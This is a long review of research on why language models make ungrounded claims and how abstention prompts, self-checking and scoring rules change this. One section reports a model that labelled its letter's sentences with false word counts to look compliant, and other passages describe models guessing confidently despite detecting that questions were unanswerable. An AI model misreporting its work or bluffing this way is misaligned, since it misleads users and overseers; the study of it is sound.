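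The bound concerns missing knowledge, so it can't explain every invented fact. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the bound doesn't explain invented references well. Books and articles usually appear many times in training text, yet models often get their details wrong. The paper suggests that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Recall failure could also explain these errors, since Calderon and colleagues found that models often can't produce facts they have encoded.

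### Tests with no penalty for wrong answers

On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average. "I don't know" earns zero, so even guessing a birthday, with a one-in-365 chance of being right, scores better on average. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score lower under its rubric than a fair response with invented details.

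Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and models, although the benchmarks themselves don't change a model's weights. In a test reported in the 2026 paper, GPT-5 answered each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice and abstained if it judged the answers inconsistent. The published scores imply that errors fell from 44% to 14% of questions. But accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

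This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from it. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, penalize wrong answers in only one run, and compare how often each version guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then beats abstaining only if

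$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. At $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would move the break-even point to two-thirds. The 2026 version has 3.) They also want each question to state the penalty, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and hold back when it isn't.

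### How often models guess

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA. The last two columns apply the proposed penalties to the paper's figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score per 100 questions, penalty 1 | Score per 100 questions, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |

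The older o4-mini has higher accuracy, but a penalty of more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. The newer model attempted half as many questions and got almost as many right. If the two models know roughly the same facts, the newer one must have had some signal for which questions to skip, since skipping at random would have halved its accuracy. Still, more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

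Larger models show the same conflict between accuracy and abstaining when unsure. AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, scores models from −100 to 100, with zero meaning as many wrong answers as right ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero at first. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 33, Claude Opus 4.7 at 26 and GPT-5.5 at 20, although GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, GPT-5.5 answered 37% of the questions wrongly and abstained on 6%, which means it gave a wrong answer to 86% of the questions it didn't get right.

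*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, September 2026) tested whether models hold back from answering, using 3,000 questions that they should mostly be unable to answer. The questions fall into four equal groups: invented entities, events after the model's training data ends, very obscure facts, and values missing from a supplied document. The models had no search tools and could not reason at length before answering.

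The composite score combines three measures:

- how often the model abstains or hedges
- how often it avoids an unqualified false answer
- how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy when it does answer

Scores for the 14 models analysed ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. Poor reading doesn't explain the range, because nearly all the models did very well on a separate check of finding information that a document did contain. Those results also make it unlikely that the restrained models were refusing every question about a document.

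The composite partly counts the same behaviour twice. If a model abstains or hedges on 60% of questions, answers 10% correctly and gets 30% wrong, it scores 0.6 on the first measure and 0.7 on the second. The difference is always the share of confident correct answers, which is small when most questions have no available answer. Şenol and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. They also found that models that abstained or hedged more were not reliably better at matching confidence to accuracy, although 14 models are too few to be sure.

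### Unwilling to abstain, or unable to tell

According to *Worth Reading* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that these outputs are "shameless guesses" because training rewards right answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones. A reader of his blog Astral Codex Ten objected that pretraining does penalise errors, since a model's loss grows as it gives less probability to the token that comes next. That is correct, but a model can do well on this measure and still guess. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday does as well as it can by giving each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. It guesses when the program draws one of those dates and writes it as a fact.

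Another reader doubted that models "know" when they are making things up and preferred the psychiatric term *confabulation*, which means filling gaps in memory without intending to deceive. If models can't tell their guesses from their knowledge, better incentives will achieve less than Kalai and colleagues hope.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that models have become more accurate mainly by storing more facts. They conjecture that models may be unable to tell their true answers from their false ones. They use *metacognition* to mean the ability to be aware of one's own uncertainty and act on it.

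The case for penalizing wrong answers depends on the difference between calibration and discrimination, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. If it is meant to answer only when its confidence exceeds 0.5, it should answer all of 100 questions and get 40 wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.75 means it should answer none, which avoids the 40 errors but also loses the 60 right answers. A penalty can change the threshold, but it can't help the model tell which of its answers are right.

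In the studies Yona and colleagues reviewed, confidence signals usually had an AUROC of 0.70–0.85 for separating right answers from wrong ones. They simulated a model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. If the 5% is a share of all questions, which fits their numbers, the model would answer about 41 of every 100 questions and get one in eight of those wrong. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would lose about 28% of its right answers, and the loss would be negligible only at 0.95 or above.

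They also cite confident errors, probes that transfer poorly, and Joglekar and colleagues' finding that training models to confess to deliberate violations did not carry over to hallucinations. This evidence doesn't show that the limit is permanent, and Yona and colleagues accept that better probes might find a stronger signal. The limit may also apply mainly to errors that come from a strong association with the subject's name. Cheang and colleagues' probes detected these errors far less well than others.

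Yona and colleagues want models to express *faithful uncertainty* instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. A model would hedge an answer if it would probably give a conflicting one when asked again. This requires the model's words to match its internal state, not the world. A hedged guess is still an ungrounded claim, but the reader can see that it is a guess. Errors that the model would repeat every time would remain unhedged.

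Penalizing errors more heavily can show whether a model can't recognize its guesses or recognizes them but answers anyway. A model that can recognize its guesses should drop many wrong answers and few right ones, while a model that can't should drop the same proportion of each. GPT-5's consistency check removed about two-thirds of its wrong answers and only a seventh of its right ones, so its answers contained a usable signal that it had not acted on by default. Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that models recognized their guesses but answered anyway, because most persistent errors disappeared once the models were allowed to say "I don't know".

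But explaining the penalty for wrong answers does not always stop a model from guessing too often. When Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5 and three other leading models the scoring rules, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, yet all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. An inability to tell right answers from wrong ones would not explain this by itself, because a model that could estimate only its average accuracy could still score zero by always abstaining. The models must have either been overconfident or guessed when their confidence was too low to justify answering. Asking for a numerical confidence with each answer would help to show which. A model that reports 90% confidence but is right half the time is overconfident. If it reports 50% and answers anyway, it is guessing when these penalties favor abstaining.

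For some questions, inability is an unlikely explanation for a model's guess. Suppose an investigator removes a chart from a prompt but keeps a question about its tallest bar. The question now has no true answer that the model could confuse with a false one. The investigator can then start a new conversation with the same prompt and ask whether the prompt includes an image. If the model correctly says no, but describes the tallest bar when asked about it, it could have detected that the chart was missing but answered anyway.

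It is harder to show that a model hedges because it is uncertain. Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn to hedge whenever a rare name appears. Researchers could detect this habit by testing the model on obscure people it knows well and famous people about whom it lacks the requested fact. A model with the habit would hedge more about the obscure people, even though it knows the answers to those questions.

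## How instructions and self-checking change what models claim

Users can change a model's instructions or ask it to check its answer. Both can reduce ungrounded claims, and how they succeed or fail is evidence about what caused the claims. If a model stops inventing dates once users allow it to answer "I don't know", it probably had some sign that it lacked the dates.

A model that declines every question makes no ungrounded claims, so any test of an instruction or a check has to count the correct answers it removes as well as the ungrounded claims.

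### Instructions given before the answer

The most direct instruction is to use only the supplied text. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of the behaviour this instruction is meant to produce. Qwen2.5-32B was given a paragraph about the University of Chicago's annual events, including ones in January and May, and was asked what the university holds every February. It replied that the text mentions no such event.

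In Monea and colleagues' Fakepedia experiments, this instruction made GPT-4 Turbo follow the supplied paragraphs far more often, though still in fewer than a third of cases. Where the instruction changed the answer, the model could evidently read the paragraph already, and the instruction changed which source took priority. In the other cases, the model may have overlooked the paragraph or still given priority to its memory. The paragraphs were all false, so the experiment can't show how often the instruction would replace a true answer with a false one when the model is given ordinary documents.

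Asking a model to quote the relevant passage before answering should help with attention failures, because quoting, like restating, puts the evidence next to the answer. Few controlled comparisons have tested this instruction. A good one would also have the model copy an irrelevant passage of the same length in a separate condition, because writing any text gives the model more computation before it answers.

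A quotation can also be ungrounded. Kirichenko and colleagues told OLMo 7B only that a college counselor was advising Betty and James, then asked which of them wanted to major in a STEM subject. The model chose Betty and, as support, claimed to quote a line from the text in which Betty wants to study computer science and James is considering business or engineering. The prompt contains no such line. A program can catch invented quotations like this by searching the prompt for the quoted words.

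A third instruction is to answer only when confidence exceeds a stated level. The nearest controlled evidence comes from an experiment by Kalai and colleagues, who told four leading models the penalty for a wrong answer. The models still answered too often. Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly would withhold some correct answers if its confidence were a poor guide to which answers were right, as in Yona and colleagues' simulation.

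### Permission to say "I don't know"

The simplest test of this permission compares two prompts that differ only in whether they include it. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares prompts with and without the permission, but its version with permission also lists "I don't know" among the sample answers, so a model might copy that answer without judging its own uncertainty.

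Kim and colleagues' comparison gives the best evidence about causes, because permission helped mainly when the model could not produce the fact under any wording and did little for recall failures. The comparison covers only questions the models had answered wrongly, so it does not measure how many correct answers would have been lost with permission.

Some tests contain too few answerable questions to measure how often models abstain when they could have answered correctly. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested an instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, using 50 items and three models. Two models made no unsupported claims, and the third made them on 6% of items. But the models abstained on 76–82% of the items, nearly always correctly, so only about ten items were answerable. The paper's larger test pairs 100 questions with an empty document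 and counts any answer as a hallucination, even a true one from memory, so a model that always abstained would get a perfect score.

AbstentionBench suits the purpose better because it mixes answerable questions with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones from 20 datasets. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others omit a necessary detail. For example, one question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but the dog's weight is missing.

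Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a *system prompt* (instructions placed before the conversation) telling the model to say "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question is vague or makes a false assumption. The prompt raised *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, with little loss of *precision*, the share of abstentions that were appropriate.

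A model can abstain on more answerable questions even when its precision stays the same. Suppose it abstains on 60 of 100 unanswerable questions with a precision of 0.9, which means it also abstains on about seven answerable ones. If the prompt raises the 60 to 80 at the same precision, the needless abstentions rise to about nine. The 20 extra correct abstentions outweigh the two extra needless ones, but readers need the rate of needless abstention to see this.

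Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as a basic inability to reason about uncertainty, but their result suggests that this inability is only part of the problem. With their prompt, models abstained more often with little loss of precision. The prompt was the same for every question, so it gave no information about which ones were unanswerable. The models must therefore already have been able to recognise some of the unanswerable questions they had been answering.

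Missing details in a question seem to be the hardest to recognise. In *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025), which uses AbstentionBench's categories, abstention accuracy was 0.17–0.42 for questions that lacked necessary context and 0.64–0.72 for questions with no known answer.

An abstention can still contain ungrounded claims. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist. Of 64 abstentions inspected by hand, 11 (17%) included false or invented information. Counting every abstention as a success therefore overstates how much an instruction helps.

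### Longer reasoning and abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models their developers had built them from, and found that the reasoning models noticed less often that a question had no answer.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning version) | 0.81 | 0.46 |
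| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning version) | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The paper's headline figure, an average drop of 24%, matches the mean of these two falls, 20 and 28 percentage points. A larger reasoning budget improved s1.1's accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. OpenAI's o1 showed no consistent pattern across its three effort settings.

Models' reasoning often included doubts that their final answers left out. One question was how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is 3 metres above the ground, with neither the ladder's length nor any other speed given. The s1.1 model's reasoning mentioned several times that the length was missing, but the model tried various lengths and finally chose 6√2 metres per second from the four options. Since its reasoning had identified the missing length, this was not an attention failure. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to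 Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally detect whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't.

The experiment's format may have contributed to the drop. When s1.1's reasoning ended or reached its limit of about 4,000 tokens, the researchers appended "Final Answer:" and had the model continue, which invites a definite answer. The judge (Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time) normally read only the text after those words. When it also read the reasoning, recall rose and precision fell. Running the ordinary models with "Final Answer:" appended in the same way would show how much of the drop comes from reasoning training.

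Newer models trained to reason don't always try to answer every question. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of people, places and other entities, the reasoning models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-5-Mini abstained on 56% and 50% of questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 49%. Models that abstain this often may not be useful, and the benchmark mostly tests missing knowledge, whereas the ladder question tests for a missing detail.

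The same benchmark suggests that a model can hallucinate less by abstaining, while losing few correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% of questions and Gemma on 58.7%. Llama abstained on most of the questions that made up the difference. If the two models know about the same amount, Llama lost few correct answers by abstaining.

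### False claims that defend an earlier answer

Research on checking began with the observation that models can reject their own false statements. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The models had to decide whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities.

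When asked whether 10,733 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly said no and claimed that the number equals 3 × 3,577. When asked in a new session whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, it correctly said no. A false claim that a model makes to support an earlier wrong answer is called a *snowballed* hallucination.

| Task | ChatGPT, wrong answers | False claim recognised | GPT-4, wrong answers | False claim recognised |
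|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 410 | 396 (97%) | 442 | 417 (94%) |
| Prime numbers | 339 | 125 (37%) | 374 | 346 (93%) |
| Senators | 153 | 98 (64%) | 435 | 323 (74%) |

The paper gives averages of 67% and 87%. ChatGPT's should be 66%, because the paper prints 98 out of 153 as 68.6%.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues argue that a transformer can't tell whether a large number is prime in the single step before that first word, and that the explanation then has to fit the answer already given. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut ChatGPT's error rate from 60% to 9% and GPT-4's from 83% to 4%. This is good evidence that most of the first answers were wrong because the model hadn't done the necessary reasoning. GPT-4 could still recognise the false claim in 55 of the 58 errors that remained.

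### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, turned this ability into a procedure. They illustrate it with a request for politicians born in New York:

1. The model drafts an answer. The draft names Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would check it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
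3. It answers those questions. Clinton was born in Chicago and Bloomberg in Boston.
4. It writes a new answer that takes the results into account, so Clinton and Bloomberg disappear from the list.

In the *joint* version, the model writes and answers the questions in one prompt that also contains the draft. In the *factored* version, each question gets its own prompt without the draft, so the model can't copy its earlier mistake. Another version adds a step that compares each answer with the draft.

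The base model was Llama 65B. The first two columns below come from 56 requests for lists of people by profession and birthplace. The last two come from biographies that an automatic checker compared with reference documents. The biography figures are approximate because they are calculated by multiplying the average number of facts by the average share that the checker found supported.

| Method | Wrong names per list | Correct names per list | Unsupported facts per biography | Supported facts per biography |
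|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 2.95 | 0.59 | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| Joint | 0.98 | 0.41 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| Factored | 0.79 | 0.38 | 4.2 | 7.5 |
| Factored, with explicit comparison | – | – | 3.5 | 8.8 |

On the lists, factored checking removed 73% of the wrong names and 36% of the correct ones. The best result was for biographies, where adding the explicit comparison halved the unsupported facts and removed only about 5% of the supported ones. Hiding the draft had a smaller effect than the checking itself. It removed slightly more wrong names than the joint version did, but also slightly more correct ones.

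Only about 17% of the names in the original lists were correct, yet the model answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly. Dhuliawala and colleagues take this as a sign that models often have more accurate knowledge than their longer answers suggest. The individual questions also reverse the original one, asking for a city given a person rather than people given a city. Many of these errors therefore look like the recall failures Calderon and colleagues found with reversed questions.

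Self-checking can't supply a fact that the weights don't contain. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data, self-checking may confirm wrong answers. A model that has learned a strong but false association is also likely to repeat it in the check.

### The model's own errors and other people's

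Models also seem to treat an error differently depending on where it appears in the conversation. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) asked models simple questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, and planted a wrong answer. One model corrected the sentence "The answer is 3" when it was in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting it when the same sentence was in its own reply, which it could have continued.

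Tsui defines the *blind spot* as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

The blind spot is the percentage by which a model's recovery rate falls when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

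Appending the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models were able to correct most of these errors but didn't do so unprompted. Tsui attributes this to training data. The median example in most ordinary fine-tuning collections contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while the medians in two large collections written by reasoning models are 30 and 170 such words. Training on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so these results don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

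Planted errors are also easier to catch than real ones. When Tsui put errors that models had made and left uncorrected into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Zhang and colleagues found much higher rates, probably because they extracted the one false claim and asked the model about it directly, while Tsui's models had to find the error themselves.

### Checking in a fresh session

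If the earlier conversation biases a model's check of its own work, checking in a new session should help. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Song then planted five errors in each and asked the same model to review them under four conditions.

| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | Other findings per text |
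|---|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 3.1 |
| New session, text and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 3.2 |
| Same session, once | 28.3% | 26.2% | 4.2 |
| Same session, a second time | 22.7% | 21.0% | 4.4 |

On a score that combines the first two columns, the new session clearly beat a second review in the same session, but not a single same-session review (p = 0.26). Song originally claimed that it clearly beat both, but the revised version excludes one run whose records Song could not verify. The new session found no more errors, so its possible advantage is that it raised fewer unnecessary objections. Even that is uncertain, because some of the "other findings" may have been real faults that nobody planted.

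A comparison between sessions should also separate the effect of the request to check from that of the conversation around it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) acknowledges that its experiment did not separate them, because the models were asked to reconsider straight after their first answer. It proposes a control that gives the original prompt and the self-correction instruction together in a new session. If that works equally well, the model did not need to see its mistake, and the instruction could have come first.

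### Training a model to admit its faults

Developers can also reward honest checking directly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, it receives a request for a report listing the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainty. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a fault.

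In one example, the user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model wrote that exact counts would be hard and that it should approximate. It then labelled each sentence of the letter "(12)" or "(18)", although the first sentence has 11 words. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement. The labels were ungrounded claims, made after the model had written down its doubts. The explanation is incentives rather than missing information, since the model's training had rewarded looking compliant.

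Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average chance that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. Read literally, that is a share of all responses, including those in which the model followed its instructions. If the model broke instructions in 20% of its responses, for example, 4.4% would mean that it failed to confess to 22% of those failures.

OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not detect its mistake. This limits the method's use for ungrounded claims, since a model that treats a false association as fact will not report it as a mistake.

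### What a caught error proves

Suppose a model writes that profits rose by 8%, then answers no when asked whether the report supports this. The second answer doesn't prove that the model had the evidence all along and failed to attend to it, because the request to check changed other things besides the model's attention.

The self-check gave the model an easier task, judging one claim instead of writing a summary. It may also have hinted that something was wrong. And it gave the model more computation, which alone can turn a wrong answer into a right one, as the step-by-step results on prime numbers suggest.

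The hint is a serious problem for Zhang and colleagues' results because they checked only claims that supported wrong answers. A model that said no to every question about divisibility or flights would have recognised 100% of its errors on those tasks. ChatGPT recognised 37% of its errors on prime numbers, so it did not always say no, but the published rates don't show how often either model would reject a true claim. Models can also be biased towards saying yes. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with claims put to it as yes/no questions, whether they were right or wrong.

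The control is to ask the same question, in the same words, about grounded claims and count the false alarms. For GPT-4's mistake about 10,733, the matching question is whether 10,731 is divisible by 3, which it is. For a summary, the investigator can mix its ungrounded and grounded sentences and ask about each in a separate session.

If $H$ is the share of ungrounded claims that the model rejects and $F$ is the share of grounded claims that it rejects, its yes/no answers have an AUROC of

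$$\frac{1 + H - F}{2},$$

counting ties as half. Take GPT-4's 87%. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the AUROC would be 0.885, and the model would be a good judge of its own claims. With a rate of 80%, it would be 0.535, barely better than guessing. The share of errors caught is the same in both cases.

Studies that include both supported and unsupported claims give weaker results than Zhang and colleagues' figures. The factored version of Chain-of-Verification scores about 0.69 on the lists if we count the names it removed as rejections. Rathmayr and colleagues asked models about a mixture of supported and unsupported responses, and the models ranged from worse than guessing to moderately accurate.

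Neutral wording can reduce false alarms, but researchers still need to count them. The critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the model not to assume an answer is right or wrong, and to report an error only if it can identify a specific mistake. A model might still infer from the request for criticism that the answer contains a mistake.

An investigator can test whether extra computation alone removes an ungrounded claim by having the model write the same amount of text before it answers, without asking it to check for errors. If the claim disappears, the model needed more computation, and the request to check was not essential.

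Catching a problem also doesn't prove that the model was aware of it while writing. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers altered a model's activations to push it off topic, and the model sometimes stopped and started again. Some internal features became more active before the model announced the correction, which might suggest early awareness. But the model also restarted when the researchers placed off-topic text in its reply, so reading such text was enough to trigger a restart.

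If the model raises few false alarms, the investigator can conclude that it can tell the claim from a grounded one when asked. Whether the original error was an attention failure depends on where the necessary information was. GPT-4's invented flights contradicted a list in the prompt, so an attention failure is plausible, and changing the list would test whether it had influenced the route. The prompt did not include whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, so GPT-4 had to work that out. Its correct answer in a new session shows that it could do the calculation, but not that it had done it when it claimed otherwise.

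## Diagnosing a set of ungrounded claims step by step

A set of ungrounded claims from one model usually has several causes, so no single test will sort it. An investigator can run the tests in this order:

1. Split the output into separate claims.
2. Label each claim as grounded or ungrounded by comparing it with its source.
3. If the source is a supplied text, check that the text contains enough information to settle the point.
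4. Ask for each fact that should come from memory on its own, several times and in several wordings.
5. Restate the evidence from the prompt next to the question, then remove it from the original prompt.
6. Ask the model to combine facts that it can give correctly one at a time.
7. In a new session, ask the model whether each claim is supported, with grounded claims mixed in.

Each step prepares for later ones, except the self-check, which comes last because it doesn't reveal what caused an error.

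An investigator who can only send prompts and read answers can carry out all seven steps. Further access makes some of them more informative.

| Step | Text access | What token probabilities add | What the weights add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Split into claims | Enough | – | – |
| 2. Label the claims | Enough | – | Detectors that read internal activity |
| 3. Check the source | Enough | – | – |
| 4. Test knowledge | Enough, with repeated sampling | How strongly the model favours its answer | – |
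| 5. Restate and remove evidence | Enough | Shifts too small to change the answer | Where the information was lost |
| 6. Test the combination | Enough | How close the alternatives were | Whether the model had the fact active while combining |
| 7. Self-check | Enough | A graded score instead of yes or no | Whether an internal signal affects the reply |

Token probabilities help most when the investigator restates the evidence. If restating it raises the probability of the right answer from 5% to 40% and a wrong answer still leads, an investigator who checks only the output text will see no effect. Karim and colleagues supply a toolkit that calculates GateGap and ValueGap for any service that returns token probabilities. If the service returns only the few most probable tokens, the right answer may not be among them, and the investigator knows only that it was less probable than the tokens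 returned.

### Splitting and labelling

The way an investigator splits a text can change the number of errors counted. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary that says the government presented new measures to stabilise prices, when the central bank introduced them. Splitting the sentence into small facts produces "the government made a presentation" and "the government introduced new measures", so one error counts twice. Two errors can also count as one. "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations" looks like a single fact, but according to the source the company was Philips and the police let it continue. It is safer to describe each error in a sentence and merge the descriptions that refer to the same error.

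Peisakhovsky and colleagues used descriptions like these to test how well language models label errors. Their benchmark contains 1,405 documents with summaries and 2,131 described errors. Four large models from 2024 had to list everything in each summary that the document did not support. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. It found 67% of the errors, and 66% of the details it listed were real errors. Newer models may do better.

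People miss errors too. The benchmark was built from an older collection with human labels. When GPT-4o proposed further errors and the researchers checked them, the number of identified errors rose by 31%, and 128 of the 500 summaries labelled as error-free were found to contain at least one. The researchers also dropped 181 examples they could not decide on, so ordinary summaries are probably harder to label than those in the benchmark.

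Models missed more faulty summaries when asked whether a summary was consistent than when asked to list every error. They also scored lower when made to split the summary into small facts first, with an average F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) of 0.55, compared with 0.60 when they reasoned freely. Most of that gap came from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The errors that models most often missed were additions that were true but absent from the document, such as a summary that names the asteroid Ryugu when the document mentions only "an asteroid". When the researchers replaced such additions with false ones, the model caught 88.1% of the replacements. A second attempt at the true additions might also have caught some, but probably far fewer. The models therefore seem to check claims partly against their own knowledge instead of the document. One safeguard is to have the labeller copy the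 passage that supports each claim, then search the document for that passage.

Many false alarms were about facts that the document implied but didn't state. Others were about details the summary left out, even though the models' instructions were to check only what the summary included.

False alarms also distort the later steps. A labeller might mark "he was 25" as ungrounded because the text gives only the two dates used to work out his age. Restating the dates won't change the claim, but removing them will, and the model can give each date when asked. A reasoning failure produces the same pattern, so a set with many false alarms will seem to contain many reasoning failures. A person should check a random sample of the labels before anyone runs the other tests.

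### Invented revenue figures

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between models, as Li and Liu (2026) inadvertently show in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*. They further trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing. They trained another version on 500 finance questions and 2,000 calculation exercises as well. Each model then summarised 240 passages, of which 80 came from companies' annual reports and the rest were synthetic. Half of the passages contained no absolute amounts, although some gave percentages.

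The table shows the percentage of summaries that an automatic check flagged.

| What the check looked for | Passages | Base model | Financial writing | Financial writing, questions and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported currency amounts | 120 without amounts | 0.8 | 96.7 | 90.0 |
| Unsupported currency amounts | 40 real ones with amounts | 35.0 | 90.0 | 85.0 |
| Unsupported trends, such as "remained stable" | 80 synthetic ones without amounts | 41.2 | 0 | 2.5 |

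The first row is the most reliable. If a passage contains no amounts, any currency figure in its summary is ungrounded. Two human annotators agreed on every such case in a sample. The base model's 0.8% is a single summary of a real passage, and the check flagged none of its summaries of the 80 synthetic ones. (For all 240 passages, the abstract gives the model with calculation training a rate of 98%, but the tables give 90.8%.)

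One passage reported that a company's data-centre revenue had grown by 142%. The base model repeated this figure. The model trained only on financial writing reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1,038 million. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of that model's summaries.

Checking the source narrows down the cause. The passage contained no revenue total, so the model cannot have overlooked one. The recurring phrase suggests that further training taught the model to supply such figures whether or not it had them. The prompt did contain the correct growth rate, so restating "142%" next to the request would test for an attention failure.

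Of the three models, the base model has by far the highest measured rate of unsupported trends. Li and Liu attribute this to faithful paraphrase. Their program was meant to flag words such as "increased" and "stable" only when they didn't appear in the passage, so it could wrongly flag a model for turning "up 142%" into "an increase of 142%". But their examples are phrases that did appear in the passages, so the program may not have worked as described. They report that a manual check of a sample put the true rate near zero, but they don't give the counts.

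The base model's 35% on real passages with amounts has a similar cause. The model had mostly copied the amounts correctly, but the program flagged them anyway.

The comparison with human labels suggests that the program's measure of invented currency amounts is more reliable than its measure of unsupported trends. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.88 for currency amounts and 0.45 for trends. Where the annotators agreed, the program missed 1% of the summaries with invented currency amounts and 46% of those with unsupported trends.

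### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. A model receives reports on several hundred companies and writes how many years older or younger each company is than its main rival. Each report gives the company's founding year, but the model has to recall the rival's from memory. After a person has checked the labels, 200 claims are ungrounded, each about a different company. The model can always read the company's founding year from the report when asked.

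| Test | Claims | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's founding year wrong in every wording | 40 | 20% |
| Both founding years reliably right when asked for separately | 120 | 60% |
| Claim corrected by restating the company's founding year | 80 | 40% |
| Claim corrected by repeating an irrelevant passage | 20 | 10% |
| Claim still wrong with both years next to the question | 30 | 15% |
| Claim rejected by the model in a new session | 130 | 65% |

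Another 200 claims of the same kind would give slightly different shares. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ claims, the Wilson formula, which Karim and colleagues also use, gives a 95% interval of

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

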